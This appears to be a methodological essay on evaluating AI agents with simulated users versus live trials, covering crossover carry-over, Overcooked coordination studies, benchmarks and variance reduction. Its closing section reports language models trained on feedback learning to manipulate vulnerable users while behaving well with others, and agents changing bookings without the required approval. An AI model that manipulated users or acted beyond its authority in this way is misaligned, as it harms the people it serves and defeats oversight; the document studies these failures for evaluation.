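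Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) tested ASHA, a system that lets people control a robot arm with their eyes. They asked 12 people to make a simulated arm flip switches and reach for bottles by looking at the screen. In one phase, the interface stayed fixed after an initial calibration. In another, ASHA kept learning from each user's reports of success or failure. In the third, ASHA was used for tasks or in surroundings that the calibration had not covered. Two people followed each of the six possible phase orders. On the switch task, people succeeded on the first attempt 41% of the time with the fixed interface and 52% with ASHA. On the bottle task, the rates were 65% and 74%.

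Chen and colleagues counterbalanced the phases to control for users' learning and fatigue, so that neither interface would benefit systematically from coming later. But people also changed how they used their eyes to suit each interface, and counterbalancing doesn't remove that change from the comparison. When reaching for bottles, one participant looked as far as possible in the desired direction with the fixed interface, but straight at the bottle with ASHA. The gain of 9 to 11 points is therefore a total effect over about eleven minutes of use per phase, including both ASHA's learning and the person's.

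Habits can also carry over from one agent to the next. Another participant had learned to exaggerate eye movements, and by the final bottle phase was also doing this during calibration, which they had not done before. Chen and colleagues used calibration data to set up the interface, so this habit changed the interface the participant used later.

Counterbalancing deals with carry-over only if it is equally large in both directions. Let *d* be the difference between B and A when each comes first. Let *c*B be the change in B's score when people have used A before, and *c*A the change in A's score when they have used B before. Each agent comes first for half the people and second for the other half, so half of each carry-over ends up in that agent's average. The study then measures

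*d* + (*c*B − *c*A)/2.

Equal carry-overs cancel, even large ones. Unequal ones leave an error that stays the same however many people take part.

Bellos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human-in-the-Loop Assistive AI Agents*, provide figures that show how large the error can be. They built an assistant in an augmented-reality headset that guides people through physical tasks such as making a quesadilla or applying a tourniquet. Twelve people did each task three times: with no help beyond a short description of the goal, with paper instructions, and with the assistant. The order was counterbalanced across all six possibilities. For the assistant and unassisted work, the success rates were:

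| | First attempt at the task | After using the other method |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 20% | 67% |
| With the assistant | 70% | 100% |

On first attempts, people did 50 points better with the assistant than without it. Using the assistant first added 47 points to later unassisted attempts, and working unassisted first added 30 points to later assisted attempts. Averaging over the two orders would therefore give a difference of 50 + (30 − 47)/2, or about 42 points. Bellos and colleagues avoided this by reporting first and later attempts separately.

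They interpret the larger gain after using the assistant as a sign that it teaches people the task. This is plausible, but some of the difference could arise because a success rate of 70% can't rise by more than 30 points. The samples are also small. The 28.57% success rate they report for first attempts with paper instructions means two successes in seven or four in fourteen.

Participants in that study mostly carried over knowledge of the task. With the calendar assistants, users would carry over habits suited to the other version, which lower B's score by 20 points and A's by 10. If the company gave everyone both versions in counterbalanced order, with a long first period and a short second one, it would measure 15 + (−20 + 10)/2 = 10 points. This is the average of the two fixed-user effects, −5 and +25, and the company couldn't use it to answer any of its questions. It would do better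 to report the two orders separately.

The ASHA study had only two people in each order, too few to detect unequal carry-over. In general, checking for it requires comparing people who started with different agents, which is less precise than the within-person comparison that makes the design attractive.

Drug trials often leave a gap between treatments, called a washout period, so that the first drug can leave the body. A gap between two agents would reduce tiredness and perhaps weaken some habits, but there is no reason to expect people to forget what they have understood. Someone who has learned how to apply a tourniquet, or that an assistant handles vague requests badly, may well remember it a month later. Even a perfect washout would only return people to their state before the study. They could then learn to use the second agent from scratch, which would give a better estimate of the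 total effect but wouldn't separate the agent's effect from the user's adaptation.

### Newcomers, experienced users and sudden switches

One option for a company with more people and more time is to let each group practise with its agent until the scores stop rising, and only then start measuring, so that unfamiliarity doesn't lower either agent's scores. This is a good way to measure the total effect, but the result still includes the users' adaptation.

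It can also be hard to tell when people have finished learning. The ASHA participants practiced for a little over two minutes, across ten episodes, and several described changing their strategy well after that. A flat performance curve can mean that people have found a tolerable way of working and stopped looking for a better one.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) describes how users' adaptation to an old language model can hide an improvement in a new one. Suppose people have learned that the old model is bad at some kind of task and have stopped using it for such tasks. If a trial then gives them a new model that does these tasks well, they may not try it on them, and the trial won't detect the improvement until they do.

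The opposite error is also possible, because a model can raise its average score by changing what people ask of it. Suppose both calendar assistants handle 90% of simple requests correctly and 40% of complicated ones. A's users send equal numbers of each, so A scores 65%. B's users learn to make most complicated changes by hand, so only one in five of their requests is complicated, and B scores 80%. B seems 15 points better, although the two assistants handle each kind of request equally well.

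The same paper warns against automatically discarding the first days of a trial as a "burn-in period", which researchers often do to let the novelty wear off. Discarding those days can amplify the effects of adaptation. It is reasonable when estimating the total effect, but the early days are the most useful part of the trial for estimating the fixed-user effect, because people in the two groups still act alike.

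Researchers can also make use of both periods by comparing newcomers with experienced users at the same time. The company could assign people at random to A or B, let them work for two months, and then give each version to a new random group. Suppose the newcomers score 50 with A and 58 with B, while the experienced users score 60 and 75. For newcomers, B is 8 points better. Experience adds 17 points with B and 10 with A, so the total is

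8 + 17 − 10 = 15.

All four scores come from real people, and since everyone is tested in the same week, the effects of a holiday or a software update can't be mistaken for learning. But the company has to keep track of people who stop using the assistant. If those who do badly with B give up in the first month, the experienced group will look skilled because only the successful users remain.

This gives the company a fixed-user effect for people with the habits they bring from elsewhere, but it doesn't show how A's experienced users would do on their first day with B. To find that out, the company could randomly assign half the staff to A and half to B for a month, then swap the assistant without warning for a random half of each group for one day. Four groups of real people would then fill the whole table: A with A's habits, B with A's habits, A with B's habits, and B with B's habits.

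The result is correct only if the old habits last long enough after the switch to be measured, an example of the special assumptions that Robins and Greenland said a crossover trial would need. Records of real conversations suggest that habits may not last when people know about the change. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined WildChat, a collection of chats from a public website that offered GPT-3.5 and later added GPT-4, and identified 246 people who had used both models for more than three sessions. By the end of their time with GPT-3.5, they had come to phrase their requests fairly consistently. When they moved to GPT-4, their wording began to vary again, about as much as a typical new user's.

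They had chosen to try a new model and knew they were using it, so they had a reason to experiment. People switched without notice would have less reason to experiment, at least until the agent did something unexpected. With the calendar assistants, that could happen on the first request, when B moved a meeting without asking. The company would have to rely on the first few requests of the day, so its measurement would be noisy.

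Such a trial also raises an ethical problem. People who are used to a confirmation question rely on it to catch mistakes, so removing it without warning to find out how many meetings go wrong would make some of them miss real meetings. The company could run the test on a copy of each calendar, but people might behave differently if they knew nothing was at stake.

### The cost in people, hours and precision

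Live trials can therefore separate the two effects on average, but they take a lot of time and money. The DALL-E experiment took nearly 700 hours of participants' time, estimated from the median of 22 minutes, and roughly $11,000 in payments if all 2,059 recruits received the basic fee. It gave Jahani and colleagues a precise estimate of the model's effect and a very rough estimate of the effect of adaptation, for one upgrade.

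The sudden switch would cost more, because fixed-user effects can be much smaller than the total. Suppose calendar scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula for the number of people per group is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / *difference*².

For the total effect of 15 points, this gives 28 people per group, or 56 altogether. For the 5-point loss when A's users switch to B, it gives about 250 per group, or 1,000 across all four groups. Each person must first spend a month with an assistant. Comparing three versions would take nine groups instead of four.

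Chen and colleagues ran into this limit when they tested which parts of ASHA mattered. They compared eight systems, including five versions of ASHA with some part removed or changed. Testing at that scale with people would have been impractical, so they used a simulated user that pointed at the target with random errors. They ran each system for 100 episodes with ten random seeds on each of two tasks. If every seed had its own 100 episodes, that is 16,000 episodes, and a person who needs 13 seconds for each would have to stare at the screen for about 58 hours.

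More money does not remove the last limitation, which is that nobody can use both agents with the same lack of practice. Randomly assigning people to agents solves this for the average effect, but it can't show how the effect varies from person to person. If newcomers score 8 points higher on average with B, B might raise every newcomer's score by 8 points, or it might raise half of the scores by 30 and lower the other half by 14. In the second case, the company should let people choose an agent or find out who is in which half. It can compare groups by traits it recorded, such as age or job, but it can't observe both scores for any one newcomer, as it could with two copies of a simulated user.

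## What did the Overcooked study isolate by simulating the human?

In a 2022 NeurIPS workshop paper, Yang and colleagues paired several agents with the same simulated human player in Overcooked to compare them. The paper is mainly about predicting human play from few recordings, but it also explains clearly why they simulated the person and gives enough detail to test that explanation.

### The game and the shortage of recordings

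*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the research version of Overcooked, a simplified form of a commercial video game. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. To deliver a soup, they put three onions in a pot, start it cooking, fetch a dish, fill it and carry it to the serving station. They share one score, and in the version that Yang and colleagues used, a game lasts 400 timesteps. The cooks can't stand on the same square, so in a narrow kitchen one often has to make way for the other.

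An agent trained by self-play practises only with copies of itself. Carroll and colleagues found that such agents did very well with their copies, but significantly worse with a model of human play than agents designed for that model. The obvious remedy is to train agents with a good model of human play, but this requires recordings of people, which are scarce. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021), the source of Yang and colleagues' human data, has between 28 and 31 recorded games for each of four kitchens. Yang and colleagues wanted agents that could work in any of about ten trillion possible kitchens, nearly all of which had never been played in.

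Their solution was to change the neural network's initial weights. A network normally starts with random weights, so its first predictions of what a person will do are close to random. People play far from perfectly, but much better than that. Yang and colleagues therefore trained an agent by self-play in about 1.5 million different kitchens, until it was close to optimal, and copied its weights into a new network. They then trained this network on recorded human games by ordinary behaviour cloning. Because the network could already play well, it only had to learn from the recordings how people fall short of perfect play. In a second version, they froze every layer except the last to limit how much this training could change the network.

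Finally, they trained an agent to be a best response to the finished clone. Since the clone's policy no longer changes, the agent can treat it as part of the environment, like a pot with a fixed cooking time. That leaves only one learner, so standard reinforcement learning can handle the problem. Training took 500 rounds of 500 games. At a minute per game, a real partner would have had to play for more than 4,000 hours.

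### A study with one participant

For the evaluation, Yang and colleagues replaced the people with a ground-truth user, a simulated user that the study treats as the real person. At each timestep, it either picks the next task greedily, plans a series of actions to complete it, and takes the first one, or it waits, which it does half the time. The researchers based the waiting rate on real players, who did nothing in roughly 40% to 65% of timesteps, probably because the game runs fast.

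The researchers then generated data as if 20 pairs of participants had come to the laboratory. Each "pair" was the ground-truth user and a copy of itself, and it played one game in each of seven kitchens. Five were test kitchens, the same for every pair. The other two were drawn at random for each pair, which gave 40 training kitchens. The two cooks each made 400 choices per game, so the clones had 32,000 choices to learn from.

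Yang and colleagues picked five test kitchens to cover the range of scores a self-play agent could reach, from about the highest to the lowest. The cooks can work in separate areas in the easy kitchens but have to get past each other in narrow passages in the hard ones.

The clones' task was easier here than it would have been with real participants, because the same program played in all 20 pairs, whereas 40 people would have had different habits. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared recorded Overcooked games by the share of the onions and of the deliveries that one player handled, and found that clones' games didn't cover the range of people's games. A single greedy planner with no preferred role probably covers even less of that range.

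The study compared four ways of training an agent. One agent learned by self-play alone. The other three were trained as best responses to a plain clone with random starting weights, to a clone that started from the self-play weights, and to the partly frozen version of that clone. Each agent then played with the ground-truth user in the test kitchens for 40 games per pairing.

The comparison is well controlled because the plain clone and the new clone differ only in their starting weights. They have the same architecture and learned from the same games. The agents trained with them all started from the self-play agent's weights, had the same amount of further training, and played with the same partner in the test. If one of these agents outscores another by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the clones they practised with.

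### How good could a prediction be?

Yang and colleagues gave two reasons for using a simulated person. First, they could compare a model with the best possible one. A real person might be "so noisy that anything beyond a certain level of predictive accuracy is impossible", and nobody could tell where that level was. Second, without users adapting, they could study the new starting point "in isolation".

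The first reason matters because simulating the user lets us calculate how much of a clone's prediction loss is unavoidable. A clone gives a probability to each of the six actions, and its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the action the user took. Giving every action a probability of 1/6 produces a loss of ln 6, or 1.79. If a clone of real people reduced this to 0.75, we wouldn't know whether the remaining loss came from flaws in the clone or from randomness in people's actions. The ground-truth user waits half the time and otherwise takes its planned step, so a perfect clone would give each of these a probability of one half, and its loss would be ln 2, about 0.69. A clone of this user with a loss of 0.75 would be almost as good as possible, even though it could predict the next action correctly only about half the time.

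The results for the clones are below, with the self-play agent for comparison. The reward is what each program earned when it played with a copy of itself in the test kitchens.

| Model of the user | Reward | Prediction loss in the test kitchens |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent, no recordings | Far above the ground-truth user's | Far above the clones' |
| Plain clone | Zero in all five kitchens | 1.60 |
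| Clone started from self-play weights | Much closer to the ground-truth user's | 1.70 |
| The same, with all but the last layer frozen | Somewhat better, mainly in hard kitchens | 1.61 |

With the new starting point, the simulated cook delivered soup, which the plain clone never did, but its predictions were no better. Yang and colleagues attributed this to the plain clone giving too much probability to "wait", the most common action. That kept its prediction loss down, but when it played, it began some tasks and then got stuck. They took the reward as support for their first hypothesis, that the new starting point helps a model of human play generalise to new kitchens, and called the loss inconclusive.

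That is a fair reading, but the ceiling makes the losses look worse than the paper suggests. If its losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, all three clones are far from 0.69. A rule that ignored the kitchen and always gave 50% to waiting and 10% to each other action would beat them, with a loss of about 1.50. The new clones had learned to play at about the right level without learning to predict what this particular user would do next in an unfamiliar kitchen. Yang and colleagues point out that reward also has a weakness as a measure, because a program that had only memorised the recorded games would earn exactly as much as the people in them.

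The zero also doesn't mean that behaviour cloning fails in Overcooked generally. Earlier clones received 66 hand-picked features that summarised the kitchen. Yang and colleagues couldn't find a summary that suited every kitchen, so they gave their networks all 910 numbers in the game state, which takes far more data to learn from.

Yang and colleagues set a similar ceiling for the agents by training one directly with the ground-truth user in each test kitchen and calling its score the "gold standard". This score shows roughly how much the other agents could still improve, but it isn't a strict upper limit because reinforcement learning finds only an approximate best response. In some easy kitchens, an agent trained across many kitchens did significantly better than its counterpart trained in the test kitchen alone, and an agent could in principle beat the gold standard for the same reason.

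The second reason, about adaptation, applies only to this half of the study. All the clones learned from the same games, none of which included an agent. Recordings of real people would have been just as free of adaptation to an agent.

### The agents' scores

The two agents trained with the new clones earned the highest rewards with the ground-truth user in almost all the test kitchens, though sometimes by slim margins. The agent trained with the plain clone did worse than the self-play agent, even though it started from that agent's weights. Practicing with a partner that never delivers a soup evidently made a competent agent worse. Yang and colleagues concluded that, without a good model of human play, assuming that people play optimally works well in Overcooked.

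The slim margins deserve some caution because the standard errors come from 40 games per pairing and reflect chance variation between games. They don't capture differences between people, since there was only one user. The paper also mentions no repeated training runs, although a second run can produce a noticeably different agent. Later studies have accounted for this variation between runs. For each method and participant, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* drew an agent at random from eight separately trained ones.

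The agents trained with clones also had an advantage that might not carry over to people. They were trained with imitations of the same user who tested them, while the self-play agent was trained without any information about that user. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) excludes agents trained against a model of human play from tests with that model, because they can exploit it. The advantage in Yang and colleagues' study is milder and could also arise in practice, since a company would train an agent on recordings of its customers before releasing it to them. But customers are harder to imitate than a greedy planner that waits half the time. In an experiment with a planning algorithm, Carroll and colleagues found that taking the human into account helped only when the planner had the exact model of the human it was playing with. The lead over self-play could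 well be smaller with real people.

### A partner who never learns to step aside

Yang and colleagues also watched the games and saw that self-play agents often forced their partner to change course, while the agents trained with the new clones stayed out of the way. This plausibly explains the difference in scores, and holding the user fixed matters most when comparing this behavior.

The ground-truth user plans again at every timestep, so it can walk around an obstacle when a passage is blocked, but its rule never changes. If the self-play agent always comes through the passage just after dropping an onion in the pot, the ground-truth user will meet it there in the fortieth game as it did in the first, and lose the same few steps. A person might notice the pattern in the second game and wait at the entrance for a moment.

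Suppose the average number of soups per game came out like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Partner who keeps walking into the passage | Partner who has learned to wait at the entrance |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 6 | 9 |
| Agent that stays out of the way | 8 | 8 |

With the fixed partner, the considerate agent scores 2 soups more than the self-play agent. But people who play with the self-play agent have a reason to learn to wait, while people who play with the considerate agent don't. Once both groups are used to their agents, the considerate agent scores 8 and the self-play agent scores 9. A study that tests both agents with the partner in the first column will still pick the considerate one, and simulating more games will only make the estimate more precise. Fixing the simulated user removes adaptation from the comparison, as Yang and colleagues intended, but it also penalizes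 the self-play agent for a fault that people might have learned to avoid.

But people might never work out when the self-play agent is coming, especially in a fast game in which they spend half their time standing still. Or those who play with the considerate agent might learn to use the free space and deliver 10 soups instead of 8, in which case the simulation would have understated that agent's lead. We can't determine from the simulated study which of these would happen.

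There is some evidence that people's play changes quickly enough to matter. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) paired people with agents in Overcooked for games of 400 timesteps, the length that Yang and colleagues used, and compared the reward in the last 100 timesteps with that in the first 100. Rewards rose more with an agent trained to influence its partner than with the other agents. Part of any rise comes from starting the game with every pot empty, but that is the same for all agents. In one game, the influencing agent put a plate near the person and went to fetch ingredients, and the person used the plate to serve the soup. This example is less clear, because someone who always picks up a nearby plate would have done the same without learning anything about the agent.

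A trial with people doesn't necessarily settle the matter either. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, 73 people played one 200-timestep game with each of six agents and afterwards rated statements such as "The agent frequently got in my way." One short game leaves little time to learn an agent's routes, so the game scores should also be close to a fixed-user effect. The ratings could at least show whether people resent having to make way.

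### Which user did the study hold fixed?

The ground-truth user's parameters come from games between two people, not from games with either kind of agent. This user therefore represents someone who has played only with other people and is now playing with an agent for the first time. On this reading, the study estimates the fixed-user effect for newcomers, not how the agents would compare after a month of play.

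Even newcomers may not play like this program. Yang and colleagues built two more simulated humans and tried them in preliminary experiments. All three have the same settings, which control the chance of waiting, the noise in choosing a task, and the noise in choosing a movement. The noise makes the cook sometimes fetch an onion from a distant dispenser or take a wrong step, but worse mistakes are rarer.

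| Simulated human, by what it was meant to match | Noise in tasks | Noise in movements | Chance of waiting | Loss in predicting real players | Average reward fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time (used in the main results) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.62 | 0.631 |
| Individual actions | 0.072 | 0.286 | 0.45 | 1.81 | 0.318 |
| Reward | 0.070 | 0.249 | 0.04 | 3.19 | 0.805 |

None of them predicts real players well. The second has a loss of 1.81, slightly worse than it would get by giving all six actions the same probability. This is odd, because Yang and colleagues fitted it to minimise this loss, yet it did worse than the simpler version above it. The third comes closest to people's reward but hardly ever waits, while real players wait about half the time. Matching people on one measure therefore seems to be little evidence of matching them on the others.

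Yang and colleagues report that their method's performance relative to the alternatives was similar with all three, which they take as some evidence that it would work with people. They give no scores for these experiments, so it is hard to know how similar the results were. The check is still useful because a cook who waits 4% of the time moves around far more than one who waits 50% of the time, so a result that depended on a slow partner should have changed. But none of the three can learn, so the similar results don't show whether people would learn to step aside.

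They may also favour the hypothesis under test, because the new method assumes that people are nearly optimal players with some flaws, and the main ground-truth user is a competent planner with one added flaw, the waiting. Yang and colleagues reply that this user scores far below optimal play, so it shouldn't benefit from their method any more than real people would. But the low score doesn't rule out an advantage, since a player can score badly by doing the right things slowly or by doing the wrong things, and a network that starts from optimal play will imitate the slow player more easily. Yang and colleagues' better argument is that real players in Overcooked seem to differ from self-play agents mainly in speed. If so, real players of this game fit the method's assumption much as the simulated user does, but people might not fit it in tasks where they misunderstand what to do.

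The researchers' second hypothesis was that the new method would make agents better at collaborating with "real humans" in unfamiliar kitchens, but no real human played with any of the agents. They say that the results mostly support the hypothesis, "giving hope that it would also hold with real humans", and list a test with people as future work.

*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) reused the Overcooked study's simulated human, the ground-truth user, and its five test kitchens to compare a new training method with three others. The new method scored highest in every kitchen. The study ran 100 games with three random seeds, and also tested with real people. Sharing a simulated user makes results easier to compare between papers, but if this one is unfair to agents that people could learn to work with, both papers' results have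 the same bias.

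## What else can simulated users measure that live trials cannot?

Yang and colleagues wrote their simulated cook, so they could work out how good a prediction of its behavior could be. Researchers can make several other measurements because they know a simulated user completely and can copy or alter it. Live trials can approximate most of these measurements, some quite well.

### How far the result is from what the user wanted

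Regret is the value of the best available result minus the value of the result the agent delivered, both judged by the user's own goal. If θ is the goal, *x* the result and *x*\* the best available result for that goal, then

regret = V(*x*\*, θ) − V(*x*, θ).

Suppose a simulated user wants a calendar assistant to book a dentist appointment. The researcher has specified that Tuesday at ten is worth 10 points to this user, Wednesday at noon 8, and Friday evening 3. All three slots are free, and the assistant books Friday, so the regret is 10 minus 3, or 7 points. A real person who never heard about the Tuesday slot might still give the assistant five stars.

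An agent that starts without knowing the goal may be unable to reach zero regret. If it has to ask a question, and answering lowers the user's score by 1 point, even the best agent delivers only 9 of a possible 10 points. A study should therefore specify whether it measures regret against an agent that knew the goal from the start or one that had to ask.

Benchmarks usually use a coarser measure than regret. *HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) has 397 tasks in six areas, including airline bookings, coding and bargaining, in which a simulated person knows things the agent doesn't. In one task, a traveller wants to rebook onto the cheapest economy flights. An agent working alone kept the original business cabin and failed, while an agent that could consult the traveller asked about the cabin and passed. The benchmark scores the business seat as a failure however much the traveller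 would have minded it.

*Interactive Visual Gym* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that watch a simulated person cook, tidy a flat or change phone settings, and give advice along the way. The software tracks the true state of the kitchen, so it can check the finished dish against the recipe. The time the task takes without mistakes is also known, and an episode succeeds only if the person finishes within about twice that time, plus an allowance for planned mishaps. The same records can be used to mark the assistants' answers to questions such as how many times the cook has visited a particular place, which many real cooks couldn't have judged. The best of 17 assistants scored 52.8% on these counting questions.

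A live trial can come close by giving people a goal. The DALL-E experiment did this with target images, and 45 people in Zheng and colleagues' study cooked set recipes in the same simulated kitchen. But researchers can't use an assigned goal to measure how well an agent serves people's own wishes. They can ask people to rate the options beforehand, though some will change their minds once they have to choose.

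### The same user with the same luck

Some of the difference between two agents' scores is luck, because one agent may get a simulated user with a packed diary while the other gets one with a free week. Researchers can instead give both agents the same user, with the same diary, delays and slips. They do this by starting the program's random number generator from the same number, called the seed, for both agents, so that it produces the same sequence. Statisticians call this method common random numbers.

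Let *X* and *Y* be the two agents' scores in a pair of runs, s1 and s2 their standard deviations, and *r* the correlation between them. The variance of the difference is

Var(*X* − *Y*) = s1² + s2² − 2·*r*·s1·s2.

Suppose both standard deviations are 20. With separate seeds, *r* is zero and the variance of the difference is 400 + 400 = 800. If shared seeds raise *r* to 0.8, the variance falls to 800 − 640 = 160. To estimate the average difference with a standard error of 1 point, the company needs 800 runs of each version with separate seeds but 160 with shared ones.

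Shared seeds stop giving both versions matching random draws once the two interactions diverge. Suppose version A asks for confirmation and the simulated user draws a random number to decide whether to read the question carefully. Every later decision with A then uses the number after the one it uses with B, so the number that makes the user mistype a date with B makes the user pause with A. Programmers can avoid this by giving each kind of decision its own random sequence, or by drawing the diary and the slips in advance.

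But shared seeds can't stop the two users from facing different situations. A mistyped date does more damage with the version that never asks. Language-model users can diverge as soon as the agent sends its first message, because the probability of each word in a reply depends on the conversation so far. If *r* drops to 0.2, the variance is 640, and shared seeds save only a fifth of the runs. If *r* becomes negative, they make the estimate worse.

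Matching the scenarios alone leaves a lot of chance variation in the results. Zheng and colleagues ran each assistant three times on the same 150 cooking scenarios, with the same simulated personalities and planned mishaps. With realistic delays in its replies, Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 25.3%, 32.0% and 38.0% of the scenarios across the three runs.

Pairing also shows which tasks a change helps and which it hurts. Wu and colleagues ran the same agent (GPT-4.1) on the same tasks with two versions of the simulated person. One worked with the agent as an equal partner, and the other volunteered relevant information at a fixed point. Volunteering raised the success rate from 52.2% to 63.5% in coding and from 66.7% to 70.0% in research. Across both areas, the agent solved 27 tasks it had failed with the equal partner and failed 13 it had solved. A trial with a separate group of people in each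 condition would have shown only the net gain of 14.

Some of these changes are probably chance, since the agent attempted each task only once in each condition. In research, it gained eight tasks and lost seven, about what one would expect if volunteering made no difference. Wu and colleagues had a language model classify the 13 losses. It attributed seven to information that came too early, six to information that was redundant or distracting, and none to an unrelated failure by the agent. The absence of unrelated failures is hard to believe without a comparison. Running the same condition twice would show how many tasks change from success to failure when nothing else changes.

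The nearest equivalent in a live trial is to have each person use both agents. This reduces the variance by the same formula, but habits formed with the first agent can carry over to the second.

### Changing one trait at a time

A researcher can make a simulated user slower, more careless or less forthcoming while keeping everything else the same. The researcher could likewise vary how quickly the user learns.

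Wu and colleagues varied how the simulated person could take part. With clarification, the person supplies missing information. With feedback, they comment on the agent's drafts and intermediate results. With control, they approve or block its actions. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent had failed on its own that it solved under each condition:

| Difficulty in the task | Clarification only | Feedback only | Control only | All three |
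|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 48 | 44 | 33 | 44 |
| Hidden requirements | 29 | 17 | 21 | 21 |
| Several people's requirements | 18 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| Repeated checking | 14 | 31 | 17 | 24 |
| A change of goal | 22 | 33 | 11 | 44 |

Clarification helped most when the person had unstated requirements, which makes sense because the agent needs to know about them before it commits to an answer. In four of the five rows, the best single form of help also beat all three together. Wu and colleagues suggest that extra forms of help can add redundant or badly timed exchanges, but luck could also explain the result, since the highest of three noisy figures will often beat a fourth. The benchmark has only 18 tasks with a change of goal, so the 11-point lead for all three forms together in the last row comes from one or two tasks.

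They also gave the simulated person three personalities in each area. The agent's success rate differed between the best and worst personality by 63 points in bargaining, about 22 in coding, and less than 7 in retail, telecom and airline tasks. But the personalities differ in several ways at once. The "senior reviewer" in the coding tasks is assertive and gives detailed comments, while the "novice implementer" is passive and says little. If the agent does better with one of them, we can't tell whether assertiveness or detail made the difference. Finding out would require an assertive person who says little and a passive one who gives detail.

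Features of the agent can be varied in the same way. Zheng and colleagues measured how long each assistant took to reply and made the simulated kitchen keep running in the meantime. Their software divides time into ticks. In the simulated flat, a tick represents 1.2 seconds, the time it takes to walk a metre. If an assistant takes five seconds to reply, its advice arrives five ticks later, when the person may already be five metres away. The researchers compared this with a fixed delay of two ticks for every assistant. In the kitchen, the percentages of tasks completed in time were:

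| Assistant | Fixed delay | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 60.9 | 33.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 57.1 | 31.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.4 | 29.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.9 | 30.0 |
| Muse Glimmer | 40.7 | 42.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.2 | 28.4 |

With realistic delays, Muse Glimmer moved from fifth of six to first, although the language models used as judges rated its advice far below that of the others. The simulated cook plans its own actions and receives a structured description of the kitchen, so it may get by on poor advice as long as the advice comes quickly. A real beginner might depend more on the advice. The delays also reflect the hardware and connections serving each model, so a company with different hardware could see a different ranking.

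Delay is one of the easier things to vary in a live trial because researchers can add a pause to an assistant's replies, although they can't make a slow assistant faster. They have less control over people's traits. They can compare skilled and unskilled participants, but the skilled participants may also be younger or more patient.

A trait measured from a study's conversations can also reflect how the assistant behaved. Zheng and colleagues sorted their human participants by trust in AI after the sessions, using a language-model-assisted reading of the conversations, so a participant could end up in the low-trust group because the assistant had given bad advice. With simulated users, the researchers set the level of trust before the first message.

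### Partners who rarely turn up

Simulations can test behaviour that is too rare for a live trial to capture reliably, because researchers can make a simulated partner behave that way in every run. If one Overcooked partner in 500 stands still for the whole game, a trial with 100 partners has an 82% chance of including no such person, but a service with 10,000 players would have about 20.

Knott and colleagues built tests on this principle in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*. They borrowed from unit tests in software engineering, in which a programmer specifies an awkward input and the correct output. Each of their tests sets up a situation in the kitchen and defines a correct response within a time limit. If the partner blocks the dispenser the agent needs, the agent should take the item from a counter. If the partner insists on delivering a soup and the agent is in the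 way, the agent should move. If the partner stands still or acts at random, the agent should take over the partner's work. Other tests put the agent in an unlikely place or leave odd objects on the counters.

The researchers mostly left out situations in which several responses would be sensible. They varied the starting positions, ran each test 50 times and used the proportion of successes as the score. None of the trained agents scored above 65%. A planner with hand-written rules scored 86% on tests with unusual kitchens and 95% on tests with awkward partners.

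It also scored 75% on the tests with a motionless or random partner, even though it has almost no memory and those tests were meant to require memory of the partner's earlier actions. An agent that keeps doing whatever needs doing will often pass them. Passing therefore shows that an agent can cope with a useless partner, but not that it has noticed the partner is useless.

The tests showed an improvement that average reward did not. Some agents started their training games from positions taken from games between people, and they did better on the tests. But their average reward with a separate set of simulated partners stayed the same or fell, so a designer who looked only at reward might have dropped the change to training.

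Knott and colleagues point out that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that an agent is robust, because no list of tests is complete. The scores also don't measure how often an agent will fail in use. An agent that fails half of the tests with a motionless partner will cause far more trouble if one in five partners is motionless than if one in 500 is.

Live trials can help with both problems. Zheng and colleagues' software forces simulated cooks to make planned mistakes, such as skipping a step or serving raw food, and the researchers checked the list of mistakes against 55 games that people had played without an assistant. They read these games, again with the help of a language model, and found 112 mistakes of eight of the ten planned kinds. They also found 51 problems that weren't on the list. Most came from the game's controls, but in nine cases a player put food on to cook and never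 turned on the heat. Researchers can find awkward cases like these by watching people and then repeat them in simulation.

A researcher could also hire someone to stand still or get in the way, which would work for a few dozen games, and the partner would at least be a person. Knott and colleagues first tried ordinary human partners, but people's behaviour varied so much that the study would have needed huge samples to learn anything.

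Forcing a mistake can also change the simulated user's behavior in unintended ways. When a planned mistake begins, Zheng and colleagues' software tells the simulated cook that the mistake is a test of the assistant, and the cook then judges whether the assistant has spotted it. A person who has really forgotten a step doesn't know it and may argue with a correct warning.

### Conditions it would be wrong to impose on people

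Simulated users allow tests that would harm real participants. HAS-Bench includes 35 tasks in which the agent needs the person's approval for certain actions, such as changing a booking. When the simulated person could supply information but could not approve or block actions, the agent stayed within its authority in only 51% of these tasks, compared with all of them when the person could only approve or block actions. Repeating the first condition with real customers would mean changing their bookings without permission.

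Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a more serious harm, manipulation, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models to win approval from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

The researchers could detect this because they had decided which users were vulnerable and could examine the two groups separately. If a model manipulated nine in ten vulnerable users and nobody else, the overall rate would be only 1.8%, which would hide most of the problem. A live trial with 100 people would have a 13% chance of including no vulnerable people. If it did include some, the researchers wouldn't know who they were, and the trial would have exposed them to manipulation.

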